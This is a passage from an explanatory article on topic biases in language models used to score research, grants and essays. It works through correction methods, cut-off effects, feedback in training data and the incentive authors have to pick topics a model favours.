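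In Soumik's tests, two models' preference for formatted answers varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose the formatted answer on mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred formatted text for mathematics and plain prose for creative writing. Each result comes from only 20 comparisons. Both answers in a pair addressed the same question, so the test couldn't show whether a model scores mathematics above fiction. Still, if a reviewer rewards headings and lists only in technical texts, a well-formatted technical report will have an advantage over an equally well-formatted text on another subject.

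### Comparing within a topic and correcting the scores

Comparing texts only with others on the same topic removes the prior by subtraction:

(E[S | q₁] + b(t)) − (E[S | q₂] + b(t)) = E[S | q₁] − E[S | q₂]

The subtraction is exact only if the topic shifts the scores of good and bad texts by the same amount. The topic must also be narrow enough for the shift to be similar throughout. "Virus research" may be too broad, since the reviewer in Thelwall's study scored Covid-19 articles low and other virus research high. The subtraction also would not remove a preference for a particular conclusion, such as support for rent control.

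A funder could try to extend this method by accepting the same share of reports on every topic, but that assumes every topic has the same share of sound reports. In situation A from the first section, 80 of 100 virus reports and 40 of 100 questionnaire reports are sound, and the reviewer scores every report correctly, so there is no bias to correct. Accepting the best 50 on each topic would let in 10 weak questionnaire reports and turn away 30 sound virus reports.

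Subtracting an estimate of b(t) from each score allows comparisons across topics. The estimate comes from reports that experts have also scored, and it has its own error. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the model's and the expert's scores within a topic, and n the number of reports on the topic that both have scored. If the experts are impartial and the model's overall leniency is already known, subtracting the estimate replaces a squared error of b(t)² with an average squared error of s²/n. The correction therefore helps only if

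n > s² / b(t)²

If s = 0.6, the break-even point is 9 reports for an offset of 0.2 and 36 for an offset of 0.1. Reducing the typical error to half the original offset takes four times as many reports. A funder with hundreds of small topics will rarely have enough expert scores for each, and correcting every topic from a handful of reports could add more error than it removes.

The correction also carries over any preference the experts share. It applies only to the model and prompt that produced the scores, so the evaluator has to estimate it again after an update. Sunkavalli found that updates can shift essay scores noticeably.

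### What a small prior does at a cut-off

A topic prior that looks small in points can have a large effect on who passes. Suppose that scores on two equally good and equally common topics follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a quarter of the texts would pass without any bias. The pass mark is then 0.674 standard deviations above the average. If the reviewer adds 0.25 to one topic and subtracts 0.25 from the other, the pass rates are

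P(Z > 0.674 − 0.25) ≈ 34%

P(Z > 0.674 + 0.25) ≈ 18%

If scores are normally distributed, texts on the favored topic are almost twice as likely to pass, although topic accounts for only about 6% of the variance in scores. The ratio of pass rates increases as the standard becomes stricter.

| Pass rate without bias | Favored topic | Disfavored topic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
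| 25% | 34% | 18% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 15% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.8 |

The ratio grows because scores in a normal distribution become rarer at an increasing rate towards the top, so a small shift moves a larger fraction of the few texts near a high pass mark. Even offsets of 0.1 standard deviations up and down would give pass rates of 28% and 22% when a quarter of all texts should pass. The differences between exam prompts in Sunkavalli's data, which seemed reassuring, were about this large.

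Applying to several institutions that use different models may not give a disfavored applicant many independent chances. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated hiring by employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Every employer used the same job description, so some of those applicants were presumably rejected everywhere because they were a poor fit.

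### Which tasks suit a fresh instance

How much a topic prior matters depends on what the evaluator does with the review.

| Use | Effect of b(t) | Suitable role for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding checkable errors | Indirect, through what the model reports or misses | List possible errors for a person to check |
| Ranking drafts on one topic | Cancels if it is the same for good and bad drafts | Rank the drafts, using repeated runs |
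| Ranking texts across topics | Enters in full | Rank only after a test for topic effects |
| Accepting papers or grants | Enters in full and grows at a strict cut-off | Advise the people who decide |
| Supplying a training signal | Cancels within a topic, can accumulate across topics | Compare answers to the same request |

The safest use of fresh instances is finding errors, because a person can check each reported error without relying on the instance's view of the topic. An instance may still scrutinize some topics more than others, so a short list of errors is weak evidence that a report is sound.

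Ranking drafts on one topic is also fairly safe if the drafts reach the same conclusion. Noise is then the main obstacle, so repeated runs help.

Decisions about papers and grants involve both comparing work across topics and applying a cut-off. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models write 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The models were overconfident, and their ratings were higher and less varied than those of human reviewers. Their reviews were longer but often missed weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The reviews were written for a research benchmark and did not affect which papers the conferences accepted.

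On ICLR papers, the ratings of the best model, GPT-5, were nevertheless about as consistent with human ratings as people's were with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for GPT-5, 0.34 for human reviewers and 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. It is reasonable to argue from this that GPT-5 would be no worse than another human reviewer, but alpha measures agreement over all papers, so it can hide a small offset on one topic.

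The narrow range of the ratings can also make a topic offset change more verdicts at a cut-off, because the offset's effect depends on its size relative to the spread of scores. This happens when a model compresses real differences in quality but keeps its topic offset, not when it compresses both equally. A conference testing model reviewers should therefore measure overall agreement and also how often papers on each topic would be accepted, among papers with similar human scores.

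A developer may use review scores as a training signal to improve another model. If training compares several answers to the same request, a topic prior affects them all equally and cancels out. If the developer instead keeps the highest-scoring texts from a mixed pool, the prior can accumulate. Suppose that half the texts are about viruses and half about questionnaires, that both halves are equally good, and that they pass at 34% and 18%, as in the example above. About 65% of the texts that pass are then about viruses. If the next model writes about the two topics in that proportion and its texts go through the same filter, the share rises to 78% after the second round and 87% after the third.

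### Pressure on authors' choice of topic

People can respond to a topic prior similarly. Thelwall warns that authors who discover a model's biases may switch topics to avoid them, for example by giving up survey research. In the cut-off example, an author who moves from the disfavored topic to the favored one raises the chance of acceptance from 18% to 34% without doing better work.

Thelwall suggests that if universities used such scores to compare job candidates' publications, health departments might appoint fewer survey researchers and more virus researchers. Grant decisions could shift in the same direction. He considers national assessments potentially the most influential use, because universities plan for them continually. A university that expects a model to score its research would naturally prepare with the same model if it could. The prior would then affect which articles the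 university submits, and perhaps which research it encourages, before the official assessment begins.

The main reply is that human reviewers have preferences too. Thelwall acknowledges that reviewers can show prestige bias and that some panel members favor or oppose particular approaches, and he cautions against overstating the importance of a model's biases. Teaching, funding and personal goals also influence what researchers do. Some fields could be no worse off, or even better off, if a biased model replaced a biased panel.

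His answer is that a group of experts presumably has a variety of biases, while a single model applies the same one to every decision. In the formula for panels, using one model everywhere means ρ = 1, since every reviewer has the same offset. Kohli offers some evidence that people's errors are less alike. He estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for his nine models. But he simulated the human panels by drawing from pooled labels, and sorting sentence pairs is very different from judging research. Experts trained in one field may also largely share a preference, as the scores in the UK's 2021 assessment may show.

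A model's preferences are also easier to exploit than a panel's. An author can run ten possible projects through a public model in an afternoon and choose the one with the highest score, but can't ask a future grant panel to score all ten. An institution could make this harder by keeping its choice of model secret or by changing models between rounds. Thelwall doubts that varying the models would be enough, because the two he tested shared many preferences. He concludes that models should support rather than replace expert judgement of published research, except perhaps for minor tasks. He adds that anyone who gives them a significant role should look for biases and try to reduce them.
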